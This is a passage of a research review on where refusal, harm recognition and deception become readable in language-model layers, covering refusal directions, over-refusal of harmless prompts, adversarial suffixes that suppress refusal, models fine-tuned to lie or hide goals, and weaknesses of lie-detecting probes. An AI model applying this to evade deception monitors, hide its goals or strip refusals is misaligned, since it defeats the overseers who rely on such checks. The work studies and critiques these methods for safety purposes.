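*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, a set of slides by Baek about the paper, lists the resulting ranges: layers 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 6 to 14 in Llama-2-7B-chat, 6 to 11 in Gemma-2B-it and 11 to 15 in Phi-3-mini. The ranges look more alike by layer number than by relative depth. Gemma-2B has only 18 layers, so its range runs from about 33% to 60% of the way through the model, while Llama-3-8B's runs from 19% to 38%.

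Li and colleagues then froze these layers so that fine-tuning could change only the rest of the model. Fine-tuning often weakens refusal, even when the new training data is harmless. Li and colleagues tested the method on ordinary data, openly harmful data and two kinds of disguised attack. According to Baek, the models with frozen layers gave far fewer harmful answers than fully fine-tuned models and did about as well on the task they were learning. Freezing the layers also meant that training took less computation.

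This is good evidence that freezing helps, but weaker evidence that which layers are frozen matters. Freezing any seven of the 32 layers leaves fewer weights to change, so a test of location should compare this block with an equally long frozen block elsewhere in the network. The layers before the block also keep changing, so the frozen layers may receive different inputs from those they received during safety training. Baek adds that the study covers few models, relies on a private dataset of 721 items and doesn't test against strong and varied jailbreaks.

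*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) screens training data by identifying safety-sensitive layers and using their activations to find harmless-looking examples that would weaken safety during fine-tuning. With these examples removed, fine-tuning weakened safety less.

### Differences that the cosine gap misses

A short calculation shows what the gap depends on. Scale every activation to length one, and let $m_N$ and $m_M$ be the averages of the scaled activations for normal and malicious prompts. Because the prompts in a pair are independent, the average cosines are $m_N \cdot m_N$ and $m_N \cdot m_M$, and their difference is

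$$c_{NN}-c_{NM} = m_N\cdot(m_N-m_M).$$

So the method detects only the part of the difference between the classes that lies along the average normal activation. If $m_N - m_M$ is perpendicular to $m_N$, the two curves coincide, even though a linear probe might separate the classes perfectly. A probe could therefore decode harm well before the curves diverge.

The absence of a gap in the first layers is not very informative either, because attention has not yet moved much information from the request to the final marker token. Anything the model has computed about harm by then is mostly at other tokens.

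Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, repeated the comparison on Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 500 random pairs of each kind. The angular gap was nearly zero in the earliest layers, rose steeply from the middle layers and then levelled off. They infer that the lower layers cannot identify malicious content, but a measurement at one token cannot support that conclusion. Their normal prompts also came from Alpaca and their malicious ones from jailbreak attacks, so some of the gap probably reflects differences in style.

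### Harmless prompts that models refuse

In the same study, Zhang and colleagues partially tested whether probes track harm or refusal. They trained probes at every layer on 100 malicious and 100 benign prompts, after removing any benign prompts that the models would refuse, so harm and refusal went together almost perfectly in the training data. They then tested the probes on 100 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. The probes mostly labelled these prompts malicious, and the result was the same with 1,000 prompts per class.

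Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models cannot properly distinguish over-refused prompts from malicious ones. The refusal rates in the same paper count against another explanation, that the probes had learned to predict refusal. On a hard subset of OR-Bench, Llama refused 65% of the prompts, but Qwen refused 19% and Mistral 15%. If the probe prompts were similar, Mistral would have answered most of the prompts that its probe labelled malicious. That probe was more likely detecting a resemblance to harmful requests, perhaps in vocabulary, that was not enough on its own to make the model refuse.

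Because of this overlap, some defences that train a model to move its activations for malicious prompts away from their original positions can also affect harmless prompts nearby. One such defence reduced the success rate of jailbreaks against Llama from 13.7% to 5.5%, but raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts from 40% to 76%. Zhang and colleagues gave less weight in training to malicious prompts that resemble harmless prompts the model wrongly refuses, and added examples in which the refusal comes shortly after the answer begins. Jailbreaks then succeeded 8.6% of the time, and the model refused 25% of the harmless prompts.

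The logit lens converts the activation at an intermediate layer into words as though it came from the last layer. In Llama, malicious prompts produced words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and benign prompts produced "sure" and "glad". Over-refused prompts produced both kinds, which suggests that the layers had not yet determined whether the model would refuse.

### Choosing a refusal direction by its effect

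In 2024, Arditi and colleagues searched for refusal by computing a difference-in-means direction at every layer and every marker token after the request, then testing how each direction affects the model's behaviour. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five marker tokens, which gives 160 candidates.

Generating and grading full answers for every candidate would be slow, so they used the first word as a shortcut. Each model begins most of its refusals with one or two fixed phrases, such as "I cannot". If $P$ is the total probability that the model gives to the tokens that start these phrases, the score is the log-odds

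$$\log\frac{P}{1-P},$$

which is positive when a refusal is more likely than not.

A candidate direction had to meet three conditions. Adding it to the activations for 32 harmless requests had to make the average score positive. The model's predictions on harmless requests had to depend very little on it. It also had to come from the first 80% of the layers, because a direction near the output might only produce the word "I". Among the candidates that passed, Arditi and colleagues chose the one on which refusal of harmful requests depended most. They never measured how well a direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

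The table gives the chosen layer for each model, along with the safety layers for the three models that both studies covered.

| Chat model | Layer of refusal direction | Relative depth | Safety layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | 15 of 24 | 0.63 | – |
| Qwen 7B | 17 of 32 | 0.53 | – |
| Qwen 14B | 23 of 40 | 0.58 | – |
| Qwen 72B | 62 of 80 | 0.78 | – |
| Yi 6B | 20 of 32 | 0.63 | – |
| Yi 34B | 37 of 60 | 0.62 | – |
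| Gemma 2B | 10 of 18 | 0.56 | 6–11 |
| Gemma 7B | 14 of 28 | 0.50 | – |
| Llama-2 7B | 14 of 32 | 0.44 | 6–14 |
| Llama-2 13B | 26 of 40 | 0.65 | – |
| Llama-2 70B | 21 of 80 | 0.26 | – |
| Llama-3 8B | 12 of 32 | 0.38 | 6–12 |
| Llama-3 70B | 25 of 80 | 0.31 | – |

In all three shared models, the refusal direction comes from the upper end of the safety layers. If one layer were picked at random in each model from those the search allowed, all three would fall within the safety layers about 4% of the time. A coincidence is more likely than that, because both methods were likely to favour the middle layers anyway. The agreement between two different methods is still encouraging, and it would make sense if the safety layers jointly build up the refusal direction. Layers 8 to 11, which Zong and colleagues found the most useful to transplant, also lie within the safety layers of both Llama models.

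Across all 13 models, though, the relative depth varies from 0.26 to 0.78. Even within the Llama-2 family, it goes from 0.44 to 0.65 to 0.26 as the models get larger. Refusal may arise at different depths in these models. Many neighbouring candidates may also score almost equally well, so that small differences on a few dozen validation prompts determine which is chosen. Layer 62, chosen for Qwen 72B, is the second-last layer that the 80% rule permits, so without the rule the search might have chosen a deeper layer.

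Adding the chosen direction at its own layer made the models refuse harmless requests, as in the example of Gemma and the benefits of yoga. The strength of this effect on the validation prompts varied a lot between models. After the direction was added, the average score was 7.7 in Llama-3 8B, which corresponds to a refusal probability above 99.9%. In Llama-3 70B the score was only 0.13, which corresponds to a probability of 53%, so that direction barely passed.

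Arditi and colleagues accept that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. The yoga answer fits this reading because it gave danger as the reason for refusing. A vector that made a harmless request seem harmful would produce the same refusals as one that triggered refusal directly.

### How the direction reaches the final token

The same paper traces part of the mechanism in Qwen 1.8B. Harmful requests have a strong component along the refusal direction at the last token, and much of it comes from a few attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step. The eight heads with the largest contributions normally attend to the text of the request. When Arditi and colleagues appended a particular adversarial suffix, text that makes the model comply, these heads attended to the suffix instead. The component then fell to about its level for harmless requests,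 whereas random suffixes of the same length left it high.

So in this model the refusal signal depends on attention moving information from the request to the end of the prompt. A suffix could interrupt that transfer without changing what the model has computed about the request. Zou and colleagues reported in 2023 that adversarial suffixes hardly change a model's representation of harmfulness, as one would expect if a model can still recognise harm when it fails to refuse. The comparison is loose, because the two studies used different methods to find their directions, and Arditi and colleagues examined only one suffix in one small model.

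### One direction or a cone

A search that keeps one winner will report a single direction whether or not the model has others. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for more in 2025, using optimisation instead of differences between averages. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, summarise their result as several independent refusal directions and multi-dimensional "concept cones". A cone generated by directions $v_1,\dots,v_k$ is the set

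$$\left\{\lambda_1 v_1+\dots+\lambda_k v_k \;:\; \lambda_i\ge 0\right\},$$

and the claim is that any direction inside it controls refusal. With two generating directions, the cone is a wedge in a plane.

The direction that Arditi and colleagues found could be one of many inside a cone. This does not contradict the earlier experiments, since they describe their paper as an existence proof, but it does undermine the inference from "this direction works best at layer 12" to "refusal is at layer 12". Suppose one direction scores highest at layer 12 and another scores slightly lower at layer 18. The search reports only layer 12, and a different set of validation prompts could reverse the order.

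Perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent. Two directions might be perpendicular at layer 12, but a later layer could respond to the first by writing the second into the residual stream, so changing the first would also change the second. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore define independence by the effects of intervention, not by the angle alone.

Several directions could also feed a single mechanism. Joad and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for eleven categories of refusal in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. According to Khindkar and Povarova, steering along any of them was about equally effective at producing refusals, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused. The model could have many reasons for refusing and one shared stage that acts on them, in which case the reasons might appear at different depths while the decision still had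 a fairly definite location.

### Two components in Gemma-2-9B

Khindkar and Povarova tested two kinds of refusal at several depths in Gemma-2-9B. The model refuses harmful requests and also declines questions about itself, such as "What is your system prompt?" They fitted one direction that separates harmful requests from neutral questions and another that separates questions about the model from neutral questions. At layer 20 of 42, the cosine between the two directions is 0.25, an angle of about 75°.

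That cosine is difficult to interpret because both directions start from the same neutral prompts. Even if the three average activations were unrelated vectors of equal length, this shared starting point would give the two difference-in-means directions a cosine of 0.5. The study includes a better check, a classifier trained only on harmful requests and questions about the model. It separated the two groups perfectly in cross-validation, and the neutral questions fell between them.

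The components also affect different refusals. When Khindkar and Povarova weakened the harm component at layer 20, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 100% to 55%, while the model still refused every question about itself. Weakening the self-reference component reduced the refusal rate for those questions to 35%, while the model still refused 95% of harmful requests.

They then repeated the experiment at two other depths and had a language model rate, from 0 to 5, how far each answer complied. The table shows how much the rating rose.

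| Component weakened | Requests tested | Layer 9 | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Harmful | +0.05 | +0.85 | +0.75 |
| Harm | About the model | – | +0.05 | +0.65 |
| Self-reference | About the model | +0.35 | +0.20 | +0.20 |

The harm component has almost no effect at layer 9 and a clear effect at layers 20 and 31. The self-reference component has a small effect at all three layers. Khindkar and Povarova take this difference as evidence for two separate circuits rather than two detectors that feed one shared refusal stage.

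I would put less weight on that conclusion than they do.

With 10 to 20 prompts per category, the 95% interval for the self-reference effect at layer 20 runs from −0.15 to +0.55, so the effect's flat profile could be mostly noise. At layer 31, weakening the harm component also affects questions about the model, as it would if there were a shared late stage. The interval for this result only just excludes zero (0.05 to 1.35), but the result fits that explanation at least as well as the two-circuit one.

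The self-reference results also depend on how one measures refusal. The refusal rate fell to 35% at layer 20, but the compliance rating, which measures what the model discloses, hardly changed. Most of the lost refusals had become deflections, in which the model avoids the question without using a stock refusal phrase. A study that counted only these phrases would therefore find a strong effect at this layer.

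Steering in the other direction made the model refuse a few harmless questions. It refused 8 of 50 with a stronger harm component and 7 with a stronger self-reference component. Random features of the same strength caused no refusals in 150 attempts. When asked how to learn Spanish, the model with a stronger harm component called language learning "potentially dangerous". With a stronger self-reference component, it replied that a language model cannot personally learn or experience things. The second answer does not describe the request as harmful, so a model can evidently refuse without any sign of recognising harm.

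Khindkar and Povarova also added the harm direction to questions that the model already refused. The model still refused more than 80% of them, but its use of words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Adding random directions produced at most 2.2. So at layer 20, the direction that studies usually label "refusal" also carries the reason for refusing.

### Harm and refusal at different tokens

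The most direct evidence for separate encoding comes from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025). As Khindkar and Povarova note, the study found that harmfulness is clearest at the last token of the request, and refusal at the last of the marker tokens that follow it. It used harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses, which most datasets leave out. At the end of the request, activations cluster by whether the request is harmful, and at the last marker token they cluster by whether the model will refuse.

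Steering experiments support the distinction between recognising harm and deciding to refuse. Moving activations along the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless requests as harmful, while moving them along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing whether the models judged the request harmful. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harm signal largely intact. After fine-tuning, models can also still recognise harmful requests that they no longer refuse.

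A location should therefore specify a token position as well as a layer. Most layer profiles use only the final token, where a rise in the middle layers may just be attention copying a result from earlier tokens. The choice of token may also explain some of the differences between models in the search by Arditi and colleagues. The selected direction came from the marker immediately after the request for both Llama-3 models, and from the last token for nine of the other eleven models. The Llama-3 directions might therefore reflect harm recognition more and the refusal decision less, though nobody appears to have tested this.

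### Refusal in reasoning models

Ordinary chat models usually start a refusal with the first word of the answer, so the end of the prompt is a sensible place to look for the decision. Zhang and colleagues compared the predictions of Llama3-8B-Instruct and its base model on harmful prompts followed by refusals. The two models differed most over the first few tokens of the answer, so safety training had mainly changed how answers begin.

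A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers. At the final prompt token, it is predicting the first word of that reasoning, so the probability of "I cannot" there is weak evidence about the eventual answer. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Reasoning Models Using Internal Representations* (2025), Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi found evidence that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B decides during its chain of thought whether to refuse. A direction in the activations of the reasoning tokens, which they associate with cautious reasoning, predicted whether the model would refuse. Changing the activations at those tokens alone was enough to control the final answer.

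This result comes from one small model trained to imitate the reasoning of a larger one, and in other reasoning models the decision whether to refuse may come earlier. But when the decision comes during the reasoning, a layer profile taken at the end of the prompt will miss it, whichever layer is used. A probe for harm could still work at the end of the prompt, since the model has already processed the whole request.

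## Where deception becomes readable

Deceptive answers are harder to label than harmful requests. Anyone can label a request as harmful by reading it, but the same false sentence can be a lie from one model and an honest mistake from another. Every study of deception therefore needs a rule for deciding which answers are lies. These rules differ between studies, and so do the layers where probes trained on the resulting labels work best.

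### Four kinds of deception label

Suppose a model says that the capital of Australia is Sydney. This can happen in at least four ways:

- The model has no better information, so the answer is simply a false statement.
- The prompt tells the model to lie, and the model, which otherwise answers "Canberra", complies.
- Developers have fine-tuned the model on wrong answers, and it now gives them without any instruction.
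- The model is pursuing a goal, such as beating the user in a quiz, and the false answer helps, although nobody told it to lie.

When a prompt instructs a model to lie, researchers can check what the model answers without the instruction. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), for example, counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right.

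That check is less useful after fine-tuning, because the model may give the wrong answer under every prompt. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) points out that a model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might have come to believe the claim, or have learned to repeat it by reflex, without any belief. The paper surveys seven families of models trained to deceive and finds limited evidence that they hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. Earlier results on such models are therefore hard to interpret, whether the detectors worked or failed.

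In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) look for "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model believes are false, whatever its intent. They accept three kinds of evidence for a belief: the fact was stated earlier in the conversation, the model answers differently once the pressure to lie is gone, or the model could not have done well in training without learning the fact. They call falsehoods of the first kind contextual, and anyone can spot these from the transcript, as with the car seller whose instructions mention the faulty gearbox. All others are introspective, and labelling them requires knowledge of the model. By this definition, a knowing falsehood can be true if the model is mistaken about the facts.

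### A peak at two thirds of the depth

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had six models write arguments for correct and incorrect answers to multiple-choice questions, and labelled the arguments for incorrect answers as deceptive. Four of the models were Qwen 2.5 chat models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and two were reasoning models that DeepSeek had built on Qwen.

The accuracy of a linear probe on the last token was near chance in the early layers, peaked about two thirds of the way through the network, and declined slightly after that. Peak accuracy was below 70% for the smallest models, about 80% for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter chat models, and about 90% for the larger reasoning model.

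The chance accuracy in early layers suggests that the two kinds of argument don't differ in some obvious word, which a probe could probably detect as soon as attention had carried it to the last token. But the arguments may not be lies. Boxo and colleagues doubt that asking for incorrect arguments captures true deception. The smaller models also followed the instructions less well. An evaluator classified 66.5% of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses as deceptive, compared with 79.2% for the largest model. Filtering removed unsuitable arguments, but poor arguments could still partly explain the small models' low probe accuracy.

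### What many usable directions imply

Boxo and colleagues also counted how many directions in the activations carry the signal. After training a probe with direction $\hat w$, scaled to length one, they removed that direction from every activation,

$$X \leftarrow X\,(I-\hat w\hat w^\top),$$

then trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until accuracy reached chance. This method, iterative nullspace projection, found about 20 directions in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in the 14-billion-parameter one and the larger reasoning model.

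A single feature could supply many usable directions and so produce a high count. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the average activations of the two classes. If the probe's direction is at an angle $\theta$ to $\delta$, removing that direction leaves a difference of length $\lVert\delta\rVert\sin\theta$. Probes trained on limited data are often poorly aligned with $\delta$. At 60°, 87% of the difference remains after the first round. If every later probe were off by the same angle, 24% would remain after ten rounds.

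If the features really are separate, the idea that deception forms at one layer is in more trouble. The Fisher ratios of independent features add up:

$$J = J_1 + J_2 + \dots + J_k.$$

Twenty features with a ratio of 0.1 each give an AUROC of 0.62 individually and 0.92 together. If a model computes ten of them by layer 10 and one more at each layer through layer 20, the AUROC climbs from 0.84 at layer 10 to a peak of 0.92 at layer 20, even though layer 20 adds only one weak feature. Repeating the removal procedure at every layer would show whether the directions accumulate this way or all appear at the same layer.

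These counts are compatible with Cho and colleagues' finding that two to eight directions worked best, because a direction can carry some signal but too little to improve a probe.

### Answers given under an instruction to lie

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models whether statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" were true or false. One system prompt told the model to be truthful, one was neutral, and one called the model a dishonest assistant that must assess the statement incorrectly. On simple affirmative statements, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 97% with the neutral prompt to 10% with the deceptive one, while Mistral-7B's fell only from 96% to 92%.

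Probes were trained at every layer to predict whether the model would answer "True" or "False". On simple templated statements, their accuracy peaked near layer 14 of 32 in Llama and layer 21 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B.

These peaks do not show where lying becomes readable, because the probes never had to distinguish lies from honest answers. With the deceptive prompt, most of Llama's answers are lies, whether they are "True" or "False". A probe could succeed by detecting the answer the model is about to give, or by detecting whether the statement is true and learning to reverse it.

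The full results also look more like plateaus than peaks. With the deceptive prompt, an ordinary logistic probe did best at layer 16 in Llama, with 71% accuracy. A second probe, designed to separate a statement's truth from whether it contains "not", reached 80% at layer 15 and stayed between 76% and 80% at every later layer. In Gemma, the two probes did best at layers 21 and 24, but the results cover only the first 32 of its 42 layers. The logistic probe's scores typically varied by four to eight percentage points around their average, which is more than the difference between neighbouring layers near the best one.

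In another experiment, Long and colleagues compared truthful and deceptive prompts using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In Llama, the average features under the two kinds of prompt diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16. The difference was largest at layer 16 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. Truthful and neutral prompts produced almost the same features at every layer, with a cosine above 0.95, so merely mentioning honesty has little effect on the features.

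But the deceptive prompt also changes the task, because the model has to reverse its answer. A useful control would ask for the opposite answer as part of a harmless game, without mentioning dishonesty. If the same divergence appeared at layer 16, it would be a sign of reversal rather than deception.

The layers that matter for producing a lie may also come before those where the lie is easiest to read. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) found by ablation that instructed lies in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct depended on layers 10 to 15. They found that a readable lying signal was stronger in layers 15 to 30.

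### Models trained on wrong answers

Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, studied models that were not instructed to lie. Zolfaghari made two copies of each of five models, then fine-tuned one on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and the other on plausible wrong answers. The fine-tuning used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of additional weights. Zolfaghari calls the result "synthetic dishonesty" and does not claim that the second copy retains the correct answers.

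At each layer, a probe had to distinguish the two copies by their activations, averaged over all the tokens in a text. The last column gives the effective rank, which is the number of directions that the whole set of activations occupies.

| Model | Layer of best probe | AUROC there | Best AUROC before fine-tuning | Effective rank across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 1.000 | 0.81 | 1.1–389 |
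| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 1.000 | 0.84 | 1.1–270 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 | 1.000 | 0.72–0.75 | 61–188 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3 | 1.000 | 0.82 | 94–234 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 23 | 0.9997 | 0.73 | 2.6–260 |

The probes separated the two classes of text perfectly after one to three layers, but they had cues that were easier to detect than dishonesty. Before fine-tuning, both classes passed through the same weights, so the AUROC of 0.72 to 0.84 must come from differences between the texts themselves. Fine-tuning added a second cue, because the two classes then passed through different weights.

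As a control to measure the strength of that second cue, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more copies of each model on random subsets of data unrelated to the difference between honest and dishonest answers. Probes distinguished these copies with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards, so any two fine-tuned copies may be easy to tell apart, whatever they have learned.

Zolfaghari argues that this fingerprint is largely separate from the honesty signal, since the cosine between their directions is mostly below 0.05. That is weak evidence, because unrelated directions are almost perpendicular anyway, and the honest and dishonest copies may have a fingerprint of their own that points elsewhere. A better test would be to train several honest and several dishonest copies of each model, then score the probe on copies it had not seen.

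The probes also generalised unevenly, which is puzzling. They transferred almost perfectly to questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, in four of the five models, but their AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on reworded versions of TruthfulQA questions. A fingerprint would explain the transfer to MMLU, because it depends on the weights and not on the subject of the questions. It might also explain the failure on reworded questions, since that test may have used copies fine-tuned with different settings.

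### The geometry after fine-tuning

A common definition of effective rank starts from the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the centred activations, which measure their spread along each principal component:

$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}.$$

It equals $m$ when $m$ directions have the same spread, and 1 when all the spread is along one line. Zolfaghari found that it falls almost to 1 in some layers of Llama and Qwen but stays above 60 in both Gemma models. He suggests that the difference between honest and dishonest answers lies along nearly one direction in Llama and Qwen, but is spread over many in Gemma.

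Effective rank cannot show this, because it describes the whole cloud and not the difference between the classes. In Qwen, the probe is already perfect at layer 2, while the effective rank is 270 at layer 3 and 1.06 at layer 5. Some language models produce enormous values in a few coordinates at the start of any text, which could cause such a collapse in either copy.

The Fisher ratio is more informative here because it keeps changing after the AUROC reaches its ceiling. It grows with depth in all five models and reaches 767 at layer 42 of Gemma-2-9B. In Llama, the average activations of the two classes are only 0.05 apart at layer 1, where a typical activation has a length of about 31. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would be twice as large as that gap. Late layers withstand noise much better, so deception can be readable from layer 1 without being reliably readable there. The ratio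 may grow for reasons unrelated to honesty, because every layer with altered weights can add another difference to the residual stream.

Zolfaghari also lists the participation ratio and the stability of the direction between adjacent layers as measures, but reports no figures for either. It is therefore unknown whether the direction learned at layer 3 still works at layer 10.

### Lies with a known belief behind them

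In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) tried to separate lying from being wrong. Nyoma trained one copy of GPT-2 to answer wrongly when the prompt contained a trigger word and correctly otherwise. A second copy, the "naive liar", learned only the wrong answers. When both copies give the same wrong answer, any difference between them should reflect the correct answers that only the first copy had learned.

For each prompt, Nyoma measured the share of the singular values beyond the eight largest and averaged it over the layers. In the smaller GPT-2 model, this share was 0.165 for the triggered lies and 0.077 for the naive liar.

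The control is a good idea, but the trigger word also lengthens the prompt. If a prompt has $L$ tokens with equal singular values, the measure is $1-8/L$, which is 0.20 for ten tokens and 0.33 for twelve. In a later experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length as the lying ones, and the difference remained. But the padding repeated the token "Note:", and repeated tokens have similar activations, so it may add length without much variety.

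Cooney and colleagues used larger models and checked their beliefs more directly. They fine-tuned two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to hide various facts and behaviours, which gave them 13 models to test. One treats the user as female in its written reasoning but denies knowing the user's gender. The belief carries over to new tasks, such as translating a user's sentence into French with feminine word forms. Across the models that assume a gender, the belief carried over in 60% of cases for the older Qwen version and 78% for the newer one.

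They tested two activation probes. The Apollo probe, which follows a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, is trained on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions. The Did-You-Lie probe reads the model's answer when someone asks whether it has just lied. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it passes, so 0.5 is chance.

| Detector | Prompted lies: balanced accuracy | Trained lies: balanced accuracy | Prompted lies: AUROC | Trained lies: AUROC |
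|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The AUROC for trained lies shows that both probes still carry some signal, so part of the fall in balanced accuracy comes from a badly placed threshold. Cooney and colleagues had already found a threshold problem in the 2025 study. Correcting a calibration discrepancy in its code reduced the share of lies caught at a 1% false-alarm rate from at least 96% to 73%.

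To test whether fine-tuning was to blame, the researchers gave the original models written instructions to hide the user's gender in the same way. The Did-You-Lie probe then scored 0.85, so fine-tuning probably weakened the signal it depends on. The Apollo probe was near chance even with written instructions, which suggests that it does not detect this kind of lie at all.

The researchers chose each probe's layer by searching for the one that worked best on prompted lies. If trained lies are easier to read at another layer, this search would have missed it.

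### The best layer across lie types and models

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested whether one depth works for every kind of lie. They trained probes on general examples of honest and deceptive answers, then tested them on four kinds of lie in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. They compared a layer 20% of the way through the model with one at 66%. They chose 66% because of the peak Boxo and colleagues had found.

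The first two columns of scores are AUROCs for an ordinary logistic probe trained on the general examples. The last two are AUROCs for a probe that was trained on part of the same dataset and reads the model's activation after a follow-up question about whether it deceived.

| Kind of lie | General probe, 20% | General probe, 66% | Same-dataset probe, 20% | Same-dataset probe, 66% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
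| False claims about its own identity | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The better depth for the general probe depends on the kind of lie, but depth hardly matters for the same-dataset probe. So both depths contain information that separates lies from honest answers, but a direction learned from one kind of lie often does not work for another. The "best layer" of a general probe may be the layer where the training lies happen to most resemble the test lies. Moustafa and colleagues tried only two depths and did not test the differences for statistical significance.

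The scores of 0.13 and 0.14 are far below chance, so the general probe consistently ranks honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents these lies in the opposite direction from ordinary fabrications. A simpler explanation is that the probe responds partly to dangerous content. The honest answers in this dataset admit to knowing something dangerous, while the lies are cautious denials, so such a probe would rank them the wrong way round.

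No single kind of lie was consistently the best to train on, either. For identity claims, exaggerations were the best training examples at 20% depth and fabrications were best at 66%. For denials of hazardous knowledge, omissions were best at both depths. A mixture of all three was never the best.

Comparing model families is harder because studies that use different models also tend to use different labels. The peak is about two thirds of the way through the layers in Boxo and colleagues' Qwen models, and about halfway through in Llama and Gemma when the label is a true-or-false answer. Even within one study, the comparison can be incomplete. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* has data on all three extra lie types for Llama, but on only one for Gemma and on the other two for Mistral and Qwen.

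Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that the choice of layer affected a probe's performance much less than the choice of honest and dishonest instructions used to train it. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the layer, training facts, tokens and pair of instructions. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' AUROC, while the layer explained 2.7% and the training facts 2.5%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the instructions explained 71.0% and the layer 5.8%. In Gemma, they tried only layers 20, 25 and 31, which lie between about 48% and 74% of the model's depth, so the result does not show that early layers would do as well.

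### Deception or the wording of the instruction

The instructions have a large effect because of how these probes are trained. In each training pair, the model reads the same unfinished sentence, such as "The blue whale is the", once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. Researchers leave out the end of the sentence so that the probe cannot rely on whether the statement is true. The instruction is then the only difference between the two classes.

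Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that the probes partly detect an instruction to lie. With the standard instructions, the AUROC was 0.984 on a game in which the prompt explicitly asks for a lie, but only 0.374 on a set of lies told under pressure. Instructions about pressure raised the second score to 0.697.

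The standard probe also raises false alarms on fiction. In one example, a model playing a spokesperson for the aircraft maker Boeing was asked about known software faults and answered truthfully. The probe flagged the answer as deceptive, perhaps because the role called for a lie. A probe trained on instructions to tell an overt lie correctly did not flag it.

A shared prompt template can also reveal the label. Nyoma trained probes on lies about geography, and they worked perfectly on science and history. But every lying prompt used the same role-play introduction, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions. The AUROC was at least 0.965 at every layer, including those where Boxo and colleagues found almost nothing. Nyoma acknowledges that the probes may have learned to recognise the template. High accuracy in the earliest layers is generally a warning sign of this, because wording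 is already available there, while comparing an answer with the facts probably takes more layers to compute.

Researchers can also keep the instruction to lie out of the probe's input. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* includes the user's question and the reply but leaves out the system prompt. The probe therefore can't use the instruction to detect a lie, although an instructed lie may still differ in style from an honest answer.

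### Lies without an instruction

The two hazardous-knowledge datasets that Moustafa and colleagues used are closer to unprompted deception, because the model lies under pressure from a harmful context without being told to lie. At the deeper layer, their general probes did worst on these lies. Such lies can also be hard to collect. When Nyoma applied only social pressure, Qwen gave in on one of 27 facts it knew.

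Hollinsworth and colleagues had much more success training probes on a larger and more varied set of 163,016 transcripts from 28 groups of sources. Half of the transcripts contain a falsehood, usually a contextual one, and the rest are honest. They then tested the probes on introspective falsehoods. In one test, two fine-tuned models both deny having the same hidden goal, but only one is lying. The two models' transcripts have the same structure once the written reasoning is removed, but the best probe still separated them with an AUROC of 0.995.

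Wording cannot easily explain that result. Traces of fine-tuning could still affect the scores, even though the probe never trained on either model. Another test helps with this problem by comparing a model's true hidden goal with other goals, and its AUROC reached 0.997. The probes also detected lies that widely used open-weight models tell under pressure about politically sensitive topics. Those models learned the behaviour during their ordinary development, so they are probably the closest of these cases to deception outside the laboratory.

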